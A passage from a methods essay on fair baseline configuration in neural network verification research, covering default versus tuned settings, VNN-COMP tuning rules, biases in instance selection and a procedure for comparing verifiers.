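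Neurify and VeriNet complement each other. Running side by side for half an hour each, they solved 963 CIFAR-10 instances, more than either solved alone in an hour.

The default settings are less clearly the cause of the differences between the tools. Of the 253 MNIST instances that β-CROWN left unsolved, two timed out and 251 ended in errors, mostly undefined or related to the network's structure. All 1,312 of BaDNB's unsolved MNIST instances ended in errors. Better branching rules or more optimization steps can't help a tool that fails to process the network. König and colleagues also reran the comparison with GPU time cut by a factor of 46.9, to about 77 seconds per instance, to allow for the higher price of GPUs. β-CROWN still solved 2,245 MNIST instances, two fewer than with an hour.

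Someone who knew Neurify could probably have avoided some of its errors. It accepts images with two or four dimensions, and most of the 1,000 errors among its MNIST failures were on networks that expected three. Adding a dimension of length one would not have changed what those networks compute. The researchers ran all CPU tools through DNNV and acknowledge that its version of VeriNet was older than the standalone one. A practitioner might well run into the same problems, so the results fairly show how the tools performed out of the box, but they are weaker evidence about the algorithms.

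### The 2022 competition results, analyzed again

König and colleagues then applied the same measures to the results of the 2022 competition, where developers had chosen the settings. The CPU tools again complemented each other. On fully connected networks, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other missed. The GPU results were quite different from those in their own study. β-CROWN dominated the other GPU tools almost completely, although VeriNet solved a few instances that β-CROWN missed, all on convolutional networks.

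They attribute the difference mostly to the benchmarks, since the competition used 17 networks for local robustness and they used 79. That is plausible, but configuration could also explain the difference. In the competition, β-CROWN ran with its developers' settings, and the developers had time to fix errors on networks they knew in advance. Running the competition configurations on the 79 networks would separate the two explanations, but nobody seems to have done so.

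The tools have also changed a lot since then. Of the eight verifiers in the study, only two, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, are among the 13 entrants that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026, and nnenum came eleventh. Vibecheck, which came second, did not exist when the study appeared. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Researchers writing a paper now should not choose their baselines from the 2024 ranking, though they could reuse the study's networks and method.

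### Why not simply use the defaults?

Running a competitor's tool in its default configuration is easy to describe, requires no tuning, and leaves little room to weaken the tool, on purpose or by accident. But it handicaps tools that rely on configuration files, such as α,β-CROWN.

A tool's default configuration can also be hard to determine. According to MathWorks, its MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN applies default values internally at run time. Researchers who save only the options they set themselves would therefore have an incomplete record, and a later release could change the unsaved defaults.

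When a paper makes a claim about algorithms, the baseline's default configuration works best as an additional row in the table, alongside the tuned one. The difference between the two rows shows how much the baseline depends on its settings.

### What published author configurations guard against, and where they fail

When researchers run a baseline with the configuration file its developers published for the same benchmark, they don't choose their competitor's settings themselves. The file usually reflects more experience with the tool than they could gain in a few weeks. Other researchers can run the same file, and the developers have little reason to complain that their tool was misused.

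The α,β-CROWN developers want people to use the main version of their code unless they are reproducing competition results. On the code page for *β-CROWN*, they send readers who want to reproduce that paper's results to the α,β-CROWN repository, which has a configuration file for each network in the paper. For other networks, they refer users to an annotated example file and the usage documentation. Someone comparing a new tool with theirs should therefore use the main version, start from the closest published configuration file, and adjust it.

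Even this advice leaves several problems. The commands on the β-CROWN page download the current version of the code, not a specific commit, so the results may differ from those in the 2021 paper. The names of settings also change. Alberti, in *Support alpha-beta-CROWN configuration files*, added an ACAS Xu file for α,β-CROWN to the verification platform CAISAR. That file has an option called "share_slopes", while the file that MathWorks reproduces has "share_alphas", apparently for the same thing. If a program ignores names it doesn't recognize, it would run an old file without that setting and show no error message.

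Mixing the two repositories can cause similar trouble. A configuration file from the competition copy may depend on code that exists only there, or the main version may have improved in ways that require different values. Authors who use the competition copy because only it handles a benchmark should say so and not present the result as the tool's current performance.

Published settings also suit particular hardware and a particular time limit. In 2026, GPU tools ran on a card with 24 GB of memory, and the limit for ACAS Xu was 116 seconds. A batch size chosen for that card may exhaust the memory of a card with 8 GB.

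Changing the time limit can change which of two configurations solves more instances. Suppose a benchmark has 70 easy instances and 30 hard ones. Configuration A computes tight bounds first and needs 45 seconds for an easy instance and 60 for a hard one. Configuration B uses loose bounds and needs 5 seconds for an easy instance and 300 for a hard one. With a limit of 100 seconds, A solves all 100 instances and B solves 70, so the developers publish A. With a limit of 30 seconds, A solves none and B solves 70. A paper that used the published configuration with the 30-second limit would report a score of zero for a tool that can solve 70 instances in that time.

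A new benchmark has no published configuration file. The usual remedy is to use the file for the most similar network, but small differences can matter. The developers write on the β-CROWN page that computing the bounds of every intermediate-layer neuron with mixed integer programming is quite helpful for small fully connected networks. Someone who started from a convolutional network's file would miss this. Trying several published files on a few separate instances takes little time and reduces the risk.

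Instance selection can also put a standard configuration at a disadvantage. Konstantin Kaulen built a benchmark for the 2026 competition by running α,β-CROWN with its standard configuration for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 instances. He then sampled 60 based on how long the tool had needed, including 18 on which it had timed out. On the same hardware, α,β-CROWN with that configuration and time limit should therefore solve at most about 42 of the 60. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to be challenging, but a new tool that solved 45 would not have shown that it is better in general, because the selection removed instances on which α,β-CROWN does well without doing the same for the new tool.

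### Asking the developers

Developers can recognize a problem that outsiders would mistake for a weakness of the method. Agate, a new verifier in the 2026 competition, scored zero, with 955 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Its developer explains in the tool's entry that a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples and that he has since fixed it. Researchers running that version as a baseline could easily have concluded that the method was unsound.

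Asking a tool's developers for a configuration also has drawbacks. One team may answer within a day and another not at all, so the baselines get unequal help. The developers have a stake in the result and may tune on the test instances if they receive them. They may also send an unreleased version that readers can't obtain. Under double-blind review, contacting a rival team may reveal who wrote the paper. If the settings arrive in a private email, readers can't tell how the developers chose them.

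Most of these problems are smaller if the authors choose the settings first and then ask the developers to check them. The developers get the configuration files, the logs and the tuning instances, but not the test instances. They also get a deadline, so a slow reply can't hold up the paper. If the developers don't answer, the authors can report that they asked.

### Tuning every tool with the same budget

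Automated tuning treats all tools alike and works on benchmarks for which no one has published settings. König and colleagues argued in their NeurIPS 2024 slides that automated configuration, selection and portfolio construction are key to the next generation of verifiers. They work on these techniques themselves, but earlier measurements support their claim, at least for portfolios.

ADA Research, which includes König and Hoos, documents a function that a configuration search can use to run α,β-CROWN. The function takes a configuration, random seed and time limit, and has a penalty factor of 10 for the PAR10 score. According to the documentation, it can only partly handle a crash or freeze of the verifier. This matters because a search tries many unusual settings, some of which will crash the tool.

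An equal budget is hard to define because the price ratio between GPU and CPU machines depends on which machines are compared. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, a 2023 workshop paper by König, Bosman and colleagues, reports that renting a GPU machine with 32 CPU cores costs about 1.4 times as much as renting an equivalent machine without the GPU. The factor of 46.9 in the 2024 study comes from comparing a GPU machine with a small CPU machine. If budgets are equal in money, a CPU tool gets 1.4 hours on a large machine or almost 47 hours on a small one for each GPU hour. The better option depends on how well the search can use 32 cores at once. Authors should report the number of configurations they tried and the hours on each machine.

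Giving each tool the same number of tries also helps simple tools more than complex ones. If one in ten configurations of a simple tool is good, twenty random tries find at least one good configuration with probability 1 - 0.9^20, or about 88%. If a more complex tool works well only when two settings are right together, and one configuration in a hundred has both, the probability is about 18%. The complex tool will probably look worse than it is.

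The configurations tried should include the default and every relevant published one, which mostly solves this problem. The chosen configuration then scores at least as well as the default on the tuning instances, though not necessarily on the test instances.

The other objection is that tuning takes too much compute time. With 30 tuning instances, a limit of 100 seconds per instance and 50 configurations, a search takes up to 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours, for each tool. That is practical for two or three baselines but not for ten baselines and several benchmarks, where it would be better to tune the strongest two and run the others with published settings.

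### Building the new method into the baseline's code

Zhou and colleagues used this approach, as did Davis and Wu. It best isolates the effect of the algorithm because the bounds, the counterexample search and the engineering stay the same.

Running the old and new methods with the same configuration doesn't remove the need for good settings. If the shared configuration is weak, the new method may solve instances that the old one would have solved with better settings, which makes the gain look larger than it is. Settings chosen for the old method can also hide part of the gain, because a new method that proves more per branch may need fewer optimization steps. Both methods should be tuned with the same budget.

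The choice of host matters for the same reason. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, makes it easy to add a custom branching rule. It solved 2,048 instances in the regular track of the 2026 competition, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. A rule that helps Bright may add little to α,β-CROWN, which already solves many of the instances the rule would let Bright solve. Some methods don't fit into any existing verifier, so they can only be compared as separate tools.

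Authors who change a baseline's code should also run the changed version with the new method switched off and check that it matches the original, because the changes themselves may have slowed the baseline down.

### A procedure for a new paper

When a paper makes a claim about algorithms, its main comparison should use the strongest baseline configuration the authors can find with reasonable effort, and at least the published configuration if there is one. A baseline that is slightly too strong makes the paper understate its own gain, but one that is too weak may lead readers to believe in a gain that doesn't exist.

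1. Fix the versions. Record the exact commit of every tool, along with its solver versions, licences and hardware. Use the maintained version of each baseline unless there is a stated reason not to.
2. Reproduce a published result for each baseline before running anything new. The organizers of the competition have released their evaluation platform, which runs its benchmarks in a container on a local server. If the numbers differ clearly, find out why.
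3. Check for errors as well as timeouts. It also helps to run SuperSimple, a deliberately simple verifier that Kaulen entered in 2026. It looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without any splitting. A sophisticated baseline that solves fewer instances than SuperSimple probably has a wrong setting or a faulty conversion.
4. Set aside separate instances for tuning, before looking at any results.
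5. Tune every tool on them with the same budget, starting from the default and the published files. Tune the new tool no more than the others, and count the configurations tried during its development as far as possible.
6. Freeze the settings and run all tools on the test instances. Print the default row too.
7. Publish the configuration files, with every value the tool actually used, the logs, and the budgets in configurations and hours.
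8. Send the files to the baselines' developers with a deadline, ideally before submission. Try any change they suggest on the tuning instances first, then rerun the test for every row it affects.

Counting the settings tried during development is the hardest part, because researchers rarely keep a full record over a year of work, but an honest estimate is still better than none.

### An imagined comparison

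Suppose a team has written a verifier with a new branching rule and wants to compare it with α,β-CROWN on a new image classifier. They have 240 images, a time limit of 100 seconds and a GPU with 16 GB of memory.

They download the main version of α,β-CROWN and first run the Tiny ImageNet benchmark with the developers' settings. They get 128 proofs, while other researchers got 140 with the same settings. The logs show that the program ran out of memory on some images because the batch size was meant for a larger card. With half the batch size, they get 138, which is close enough to 140.

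There is no published file for the new network. The team sets aside 40 images for tuning and gives each tool 20 configurations, which takes at most 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, per tool. For α,β-CROWN, the 20 include the default and the files for three similar networks. They also build their branching rule into α,β-CROWN and tune that version in the same way. On the other 200 images, they get these results:

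| Tool and configuration | Solved |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, default | 112 |
| α,β-CROWN, best published file for a similar network | 139 |
| α,β-CROWN, tuned | 146 |
| α,β-CROWN with the new branching rule, tuned | 151 |
| New verifier, tuned | 150 |

The new verifier leads by 38 instances over the default, by 11 over the published file and by four over the tuned baseline. Suppose the lead of four comes from nine instances that only the new verifier solved and five that only α,β-CROWN solved. If the two tools were equally likely to win each of these 14 instances, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time, so the team can't claim that its verifier is stronger.

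The branching rule looks more promising, since adding it to the same code solves five more instances. The team sends its files to the α,β-CROWN developers, who suggest a setting that was outside the search. The setting helps on the tuning images, so the team uses it to rerun tuned α,β-CROWN with and without the rule, which solve 152 and 149 instances. The paper can report a gain of three instances from the rule, along with how many instances each version solved that the other didn't. The team can keep the default row in the table so users can see what to expect if they don't adjust α,β-CROWN.

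## How far does VNN-COMP remove the problem?

VNN-COMP removes the main cause of tuning asymmetry, authors running other people's tools. Each team submits its own verifier with the settings it wants, and the organisers run every entry. The remaining asymmetry comes mostly from differences in how much work each team has put into its own tool, which the rules on tuning have only partly limited.

### How the tuning rules developed

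The first competition, in 2020, did little to remove the problem. Brix and colleagues describe it as a friendly event with no winner, in which eight teams ran their tools on their own hardware. The machines had between 4 and 40 CPUs and between 16 and 756 GB of memory, so the results were not comparable.

The organisers took over the runs in 2021. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that twelve teams submitted tools by the end of June, and that the organisers spent two weeks running them on rented Amazon servers. Each team could choose a server with a strong processor or one with a graphics card, at about the same price. Teams could tune for each benchmark on a first set of instances, and the organisers encouraged benchmark proposers to supply a script that would draw new instances for the final run.

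These random draws became mandatory in 2022. Tuning for each benchmark was still allowed, and in practice teams also tuned for each network, because a program can detect a network's size and layers when it starts and choose settings to match. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) report in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* that teams chose their settings before the final test sets became public. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* repeats this statement.

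These rules allowed MN-BaB's developers to pick its verification mode by hand for each benchmark or type of network in 2022, when the tool came second. It could split neurons, split inputs or pass the whole problem to a mixed integer solver, and it used 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic depending on the benchmark.

Teams also had time and computing power for this work. Since 2022, an automated system has let them test on the same kind of server that the final run uses, and in that first year a laboratory at ETH Zurich paid for as many tests as they wanted. In 2025, the organisers finalised the benchmarks on 21 June and the tools were due 23 days later, on 14 July, according to the VNN-COMP site. For 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) gives deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for the teams' scripts, 53 days apart.

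Drawing new instances at the end stops a team from benefiting from settings that suit only particular images. The team can still benefit from settings that suit the network, since the network stays the same. In the earlier example of twenty tries against one, the competition would remove the part of the lead that came from luck but not the part that came from better settings.

### Did the rules change in 2026?

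Ladner and colleagues write in their abstract that tool authors provided the parameters, but they don't say that the parameters had to be fixed before the test sets appeared. The rule probably hasn't changed, since the sentence matches the one in the 2021 abstract almost word for word and may have been reused. Wooding also announced procedures similar to those of the previous couple of years, and the VNN-COMP site still asks proposers for benchmarks that generate their instances from a random seed.

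Some instances were still known in advance. ACAS Xu consists of the same 186 combinations of network and property as before. TLLVerifyBench, a benchmark of networks with a special lattice structure, uses existing networks, and the time limit determines which of them the organisers include. Each instance of cersyve, a benchmark from control engineering, requires checking whether a safety property holds in a system's entire state space, so there is nothing to choose at random. These three benchmarks contribute only 230 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, the part of the competition with the most widely supported benchmarks, but they account for an eighth of the possible points because every benchmark has the same weight.

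A fourth benchmark, Relusplitter, starts from instances of earlier competitions. It rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which more ReLUs can switch between active and inactive, which makes the same property harder to prove. It also includes the original instances.

Knowing the instances in advance probably changed little at the top of the ranking. α,β-CROWN, for example, already solved all of ACAS Xu with its developers' published settings. Knowing the networks matters more, because 15 of the 24 regular-track benchmarks have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names, and these contain 2,576 instances, about three quarters of the total. A team that has entered since then has had years to find good settings for those networks, even if the images are new each time.

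### What stays unequal between the teams?

The 2026 α,β-CROWN team has nine listed members, while Agate and SobolBox, a tool that searches for counterexamples by sampling, were each the work of one person. All teams have the same deadline, choice of servers and access to the benchmarks, but the rules can't equalize the number of hours each team works.

Teams can also propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the regular track, one of them with outside collaborators. Its members therefore knew those networks before other teams did and influenced which kinds of problem the competition covers. Other teams can do the same, and a benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, which limits this advantage. Several organisers also develop competing tools, including NNV, CORA, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck. The organisers publish all result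 files and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the totals.

A tool's VNN-COMP ranking is specific to the hardware used, because servers of equal price do not suit all tools equally. ERAN's developers noted in 2021 that their tool needed both a strong processor and a strong graphics card, and that on the competition's GPU server one limited the other. α,β-CROWN's developers found mixed integer programming useful on some benchmarks on the same server, but expected it to help more on a machine with a better processor.

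The competition also leaves out tools whose developers don't enter. In 2022, 18 teams registered and 11 submitted a tool. Brix and colleagues suspect that many of the others could not take on the work of supporting so many different benchmarks. MN-BaB and VeriNet, which placed second and third that year, are not among the 13 tools of 2026. Their absence doesn't show that they are weak, although their code has probably fallen behind.

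A perfectly fair ranking of this kind would still measure how well verifiers perform when their developers tune them. Brix and colleagues write that the tuning rules let teams "showcase the maximum performance of their tools". A user with a new network and no expert help will get worse performance, as the reruns with default settings showed.

### What the 2026 results say about tuning

The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others received proportionally fewer, so the maximum score in the regular track was 2,400. Within a benchmark, a tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one or for claiming a violation without a valid counterexample.

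| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or invalid | What the entry says about tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | Nothing |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | None needed |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | Approach adapted to each benchmark |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | One fixed sequence of steps |
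| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 | Smaller batches for large networks |

The rows for NeuralSAT and NNV don't isolate the effect of tuning. NeuralSAT, the untuned tool, did better, but the two tools differ in almost everything else. NNV computes the set of all outputs that a network can reach, and it does so on the CPU, except in one method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. For each benchmark, its developers choose whether to start with a rough approximation or the exact method. Without that choice, NNV might have done even worse. Measuring the effect of such adjustments would require running the same tool with and without them.

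NeuralSAT's result is also hard to interpret. Its 94 wrong or invalid answers lost it 14,100 points before scaling, more than half of the 26,370 it earned, and it finished only 88 points behind PyRAT in third place. Either a fault in how it wrote its counterexamples or genuine errors could have decided that order. The 2025 and 2026 reports also give the same commit for NeuralSAT. If the developers entered the 2025 program unchanged, it ran on the new benchmarks without any adjustment, which supports their claim that it needs none. It would also mean that a year-old tool competed with newer ones. Alternatively, someone may have copied the commit from the earlier report, as seems to have happened in 2024.

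### SuperSimple as a lower limit

Kaulen's SuperSimple, a deliberately simple verifier, shows how well basic methods can perform. It first runs a gradient-based attack. If that finds no counterexample, it tries linear bounds, first with fixed slopes and then with optimised ones. No setting depends on the benchmark.

SuperSimple decided 1,551 instances, 49% of the 3,164 decided by the winner, α,β-CROWN. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Simple methods are apparently enough to find counterexamples on most of these benchmarks, but proofs need the splitting and extra constraints that SuperSimple lacks.

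Tuning accounts for an unknown share of the 1,613-instance gap because the two tools also differ in other ways. SuperSimple uses the same bounding library as α,β-CROWN, auto_LiRPA, but it has no branch and bound, cutting planes or mixed integer programming, and it ran on a server without a graphics card. A run of α,β-CROWN with its default configuration on the same server would be a more useful comparison, but no one entered one.

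SuperSimple's total also depends on how the proposers chose their instances. The α,β-CROWN team removed every CIFAR-100 image that plain linear bounds could verify, and it filtered Tiny ImageNet similarly. For ViT, a benchmark of small vision transformers, it also removed images on which a strong attack found a counterexample. SuperSimple's first two steps are an attack and plain linear bounds, so these filters removed many instances it would have solved. It would look considerably better on randomly chosen images.

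Kaulen suggests that SuperSimple could also expose unnecessary overhead or poor settings in more advanced verifiers. ACT, a new tool from the University of New South Wales, decided 1,558 instances, only seven more than SuperSimple, and nnenum decided 1,378. ACT and nnenum produced more proofs than SuperSimple (799 and 683) but clearly fewer counterexamples (759 and 695). The shortfall is partly due to their developers entering them on only some of the benchmarks. Still, a better attack before the proof attempt might be an easy way to improve both.

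### Vibecheck's second place

Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner's score and decided 56 fewer instances. Its two developers worked on it for two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. This suggests that a tool can compete at this level without years of accumulated adjustments. However, the developers could start from what other groups had learned, because Vibecheck's methods, including zonotopes (geometric enclosures), optimised slopes and mixed integer programming, are mostly known from the literature.

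It is unclear how much tuning went into the tool. A coding assistant can repeatedly run a program on public benchmarks and change the code after each failure, building rules that suit those benchmarks into the program without anyone writing a settings file. Tuning budgets are usually measured by the number of configurations tried. By that measure the tool's budget might have been enormous or small, and its entry gives no figure.

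The extended track offers a weak check on whether a tool is fitted narrowly to the older benchmarks. It contains six benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for, and four of them have 2026 in their names. Vibecheck scored 574 of 600 points (96%) there, about the same as its 95% in the regular track. A narrowly fitted tool would probably have scored lower. But the new benchmarks were also public before the submission deadline, so this result does not show how Vibecheck would do on networks its developers had never seen.

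### Choosing instances by α,β-CROWN's running time

In 2026 Kaulen also contributed Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark of 60 instances that he selected by the running time of α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration. From each of six networks he took two instances that ran for up to 10 seconds, two that ran for 10 to 100 seconds, three that ran for 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three still undecided after 1,000 seconds. This selection raised the share of undecided instances from 5% in the original set to 30% in the benchmark.

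An example shows how much this can handicap the tool and settings used for the selection. Suppose tools A and B each time out on 500 of 10,000 instances, and 300 of these timeouts are the same for both. Someone then draws 60 instances, 18 from A's timeouts and 42 from the ones A solved. A solves 42 of the 60. B solves about 7 of the 18, since it solved 200 of A's 500 timeouts, and nearly all of the other 42, for a total of about 48. B appears to be six instances better, although the tools are equally strong.

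The bias shrinks when two tools fail on the same instances. If A and B shared 450 of their 500 timeouts, B would solve only about 44. Verifiers that resemble α,β-CROWN, or that use its bounding library, therefore benefit less from the selection than tools that work differently.

α,β-CROWN with other settings is also a tool B in this sense. The developers don't have to enter the competition with the standard configuration, and any change that solves different instances has a head start on this benchmark. A paper that used these 60 instances to measure what tuning α,β-CROWN is worth would therefore overstate the gain, even if the new settings were no better on average.

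The time limit also makes the standard configuration look a little worse. The benchmark allows six hours for 60 instances, an average of 360 seconds each, while the selection allowed 1,000. Some of the 18 instances that took between 100 and 1,000 seconds will therefore also time out. If their running times were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and every limit were 360 seconds, the standard configuration would solve about 10 of the 18, and about 34 of all 60, on the same hardware.

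Some selection by difficulty is hard to avoid, because a benchmark that every tool solves completely can't separate them. The SAT Competition, for logic solvers such as Kissat, has a similar rule but uses a less biased reference. Each team in its main track submits 20 new instances, and at least ten of them should take the old solver MiniSat at least a minute and be solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. This way, no current competitor defines what counts as easy for everyone. A verification benchmark could come close to this by timing several different verifiers and choosing from the instances that at least one of them found hard.

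### What a paper gains and loses by reusing the results

A paper that copies competition results gets baselines configured by their own developers and run by neutral organisers, with licences in place and counterexamples checked. Few research groups could do the same for a dozen tools. The organisers publish a result file for each tool, so a paper can report totals and also show which instances only the new verifier solved.

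Comparing a new tool with past VNN-COMP results loses the competition's common conditions, because the new tool usually runs on different hardware and its developers have already seen the final instances. Running the tool on the organisers' public evaluation platform reduces the hardware difference, but the developers have still seen the instances, and the platform makes it easier to test the tool on them many times before publishing.

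Copying competition scores is worse than copying counts of solved instances, because scores depend on which other tools competed. A tool that solves 90 instances gets 90 points if the best tool solves 100, but 60 points if a newcomer solves 150 the next year. Close rankings can also depend on scoring details. In 2021, whether ERAN or OVAL came third depended on how the organisers measured startup time and settled contradictory answers. In 2025, NNV and nnenum swapped places under an alternative scoring scheme.

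The scoring incentives have also changed. In 2021 and 2022, the fastest tool on an instance received two points on top of the ten for a correct answer, so teams had a reason to tune for speed even on instances their tool would solve anyway. Since 2025 there has been no speed bonus, and only the number of instances decided within the time limit matters. Running times from the two periods may therefore reflect different goals.

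A count of proofs can also mix different kinds of guarantee. SobolBox's developer calls its positive answers "high-confidence but unsound", because the tool samples the network's outputs instead of bounding them, but the 2026 tables list 204 proofs for it. The same question applies to any of NNV's 1,028 proofs that came from its probabilistic method, and how many did is unknown. A paper that compares a sound verifier with these counts gives the baseline credit for an easier task.

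Reusing configuration files lets authors run the baseline on their own machine, with the current version and the same time limit as their own tool, but the settings may not suit the new conditions.

The short papers in which developers describe their entries can help readers interpret a file. VNN-COMP's 2026 call for these papers required a section on setup and suggested that teams state whether the tool ran with its defaults and, if not, summarise the configuration for each benchmark category. But the papers are optional, and final versions were due on 29 May, the day participants were to vote on the benchmarks and a month before the scripts were due. The submitted code is the more reliable record because the papers omit any tuning done in June.

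### Proposals to restrict tuning

Brix and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the competition might restrict tuning on some or all benchmarks, to push developers towards verifiers that choose their own settings, which would help users with new problems. They also thought a stricter rule would make tests across years more meaningful, because some tools are so closely fitted to one year's benchmarks that their results on another year's are weak evidence of whether the field has improved. Three years later, Ladner and colleagues still list reducing tool tuning among the ideas for future competitions, along with special benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year.

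SV-COMP, the annual software verification competition, has a stricter rule than VNN-COMP, requiring each tool to use a single set of parameters for all categories. The same rule at VNN-COMP would stop teams from submitting a separate settings file for each benchmark. It would constrain α,β-CROWN more than NeuralSAT, at least until α,β-CROWN's developers moved their per-benchmark choices into the code.

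The rule's weakness is that a program with one official configuration can still choose settings by network, for example with a line equivalent to "if the network has five inputs and 300 neurons, split inputs and use batches of 1,000". Such a line might be a sensible general setting for small networks or just the ACAS Xu settings file in another form, and the organisers could hardly tell which from the code.

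To address this, Brix and colleagues propose generating random networks as well as random specifications. Rules that recognise a known network would then be useless, but rules based on a network's size or structure would still work. The SAT ReLU benchmark already comes close to this. It turns randomly generated logical formulas into networks, 100 of them in 2026, and its proposer knows the correct answer for each. The organisers could generate a new set after the submission deadline with almost no effort. Doing the same for image classifiers would take more work, because someone would have to train new networks each year and make sure they were neither too easy nor too hard for current tools.

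Restricting tuning on every benchmark would hide what a tool can do at its best, which matters to engineers who verify one important network and can spend weeks on its settings. Restricting it on only some benchmarks would keep that information and also show how well each tool performs without tuning by its developers.
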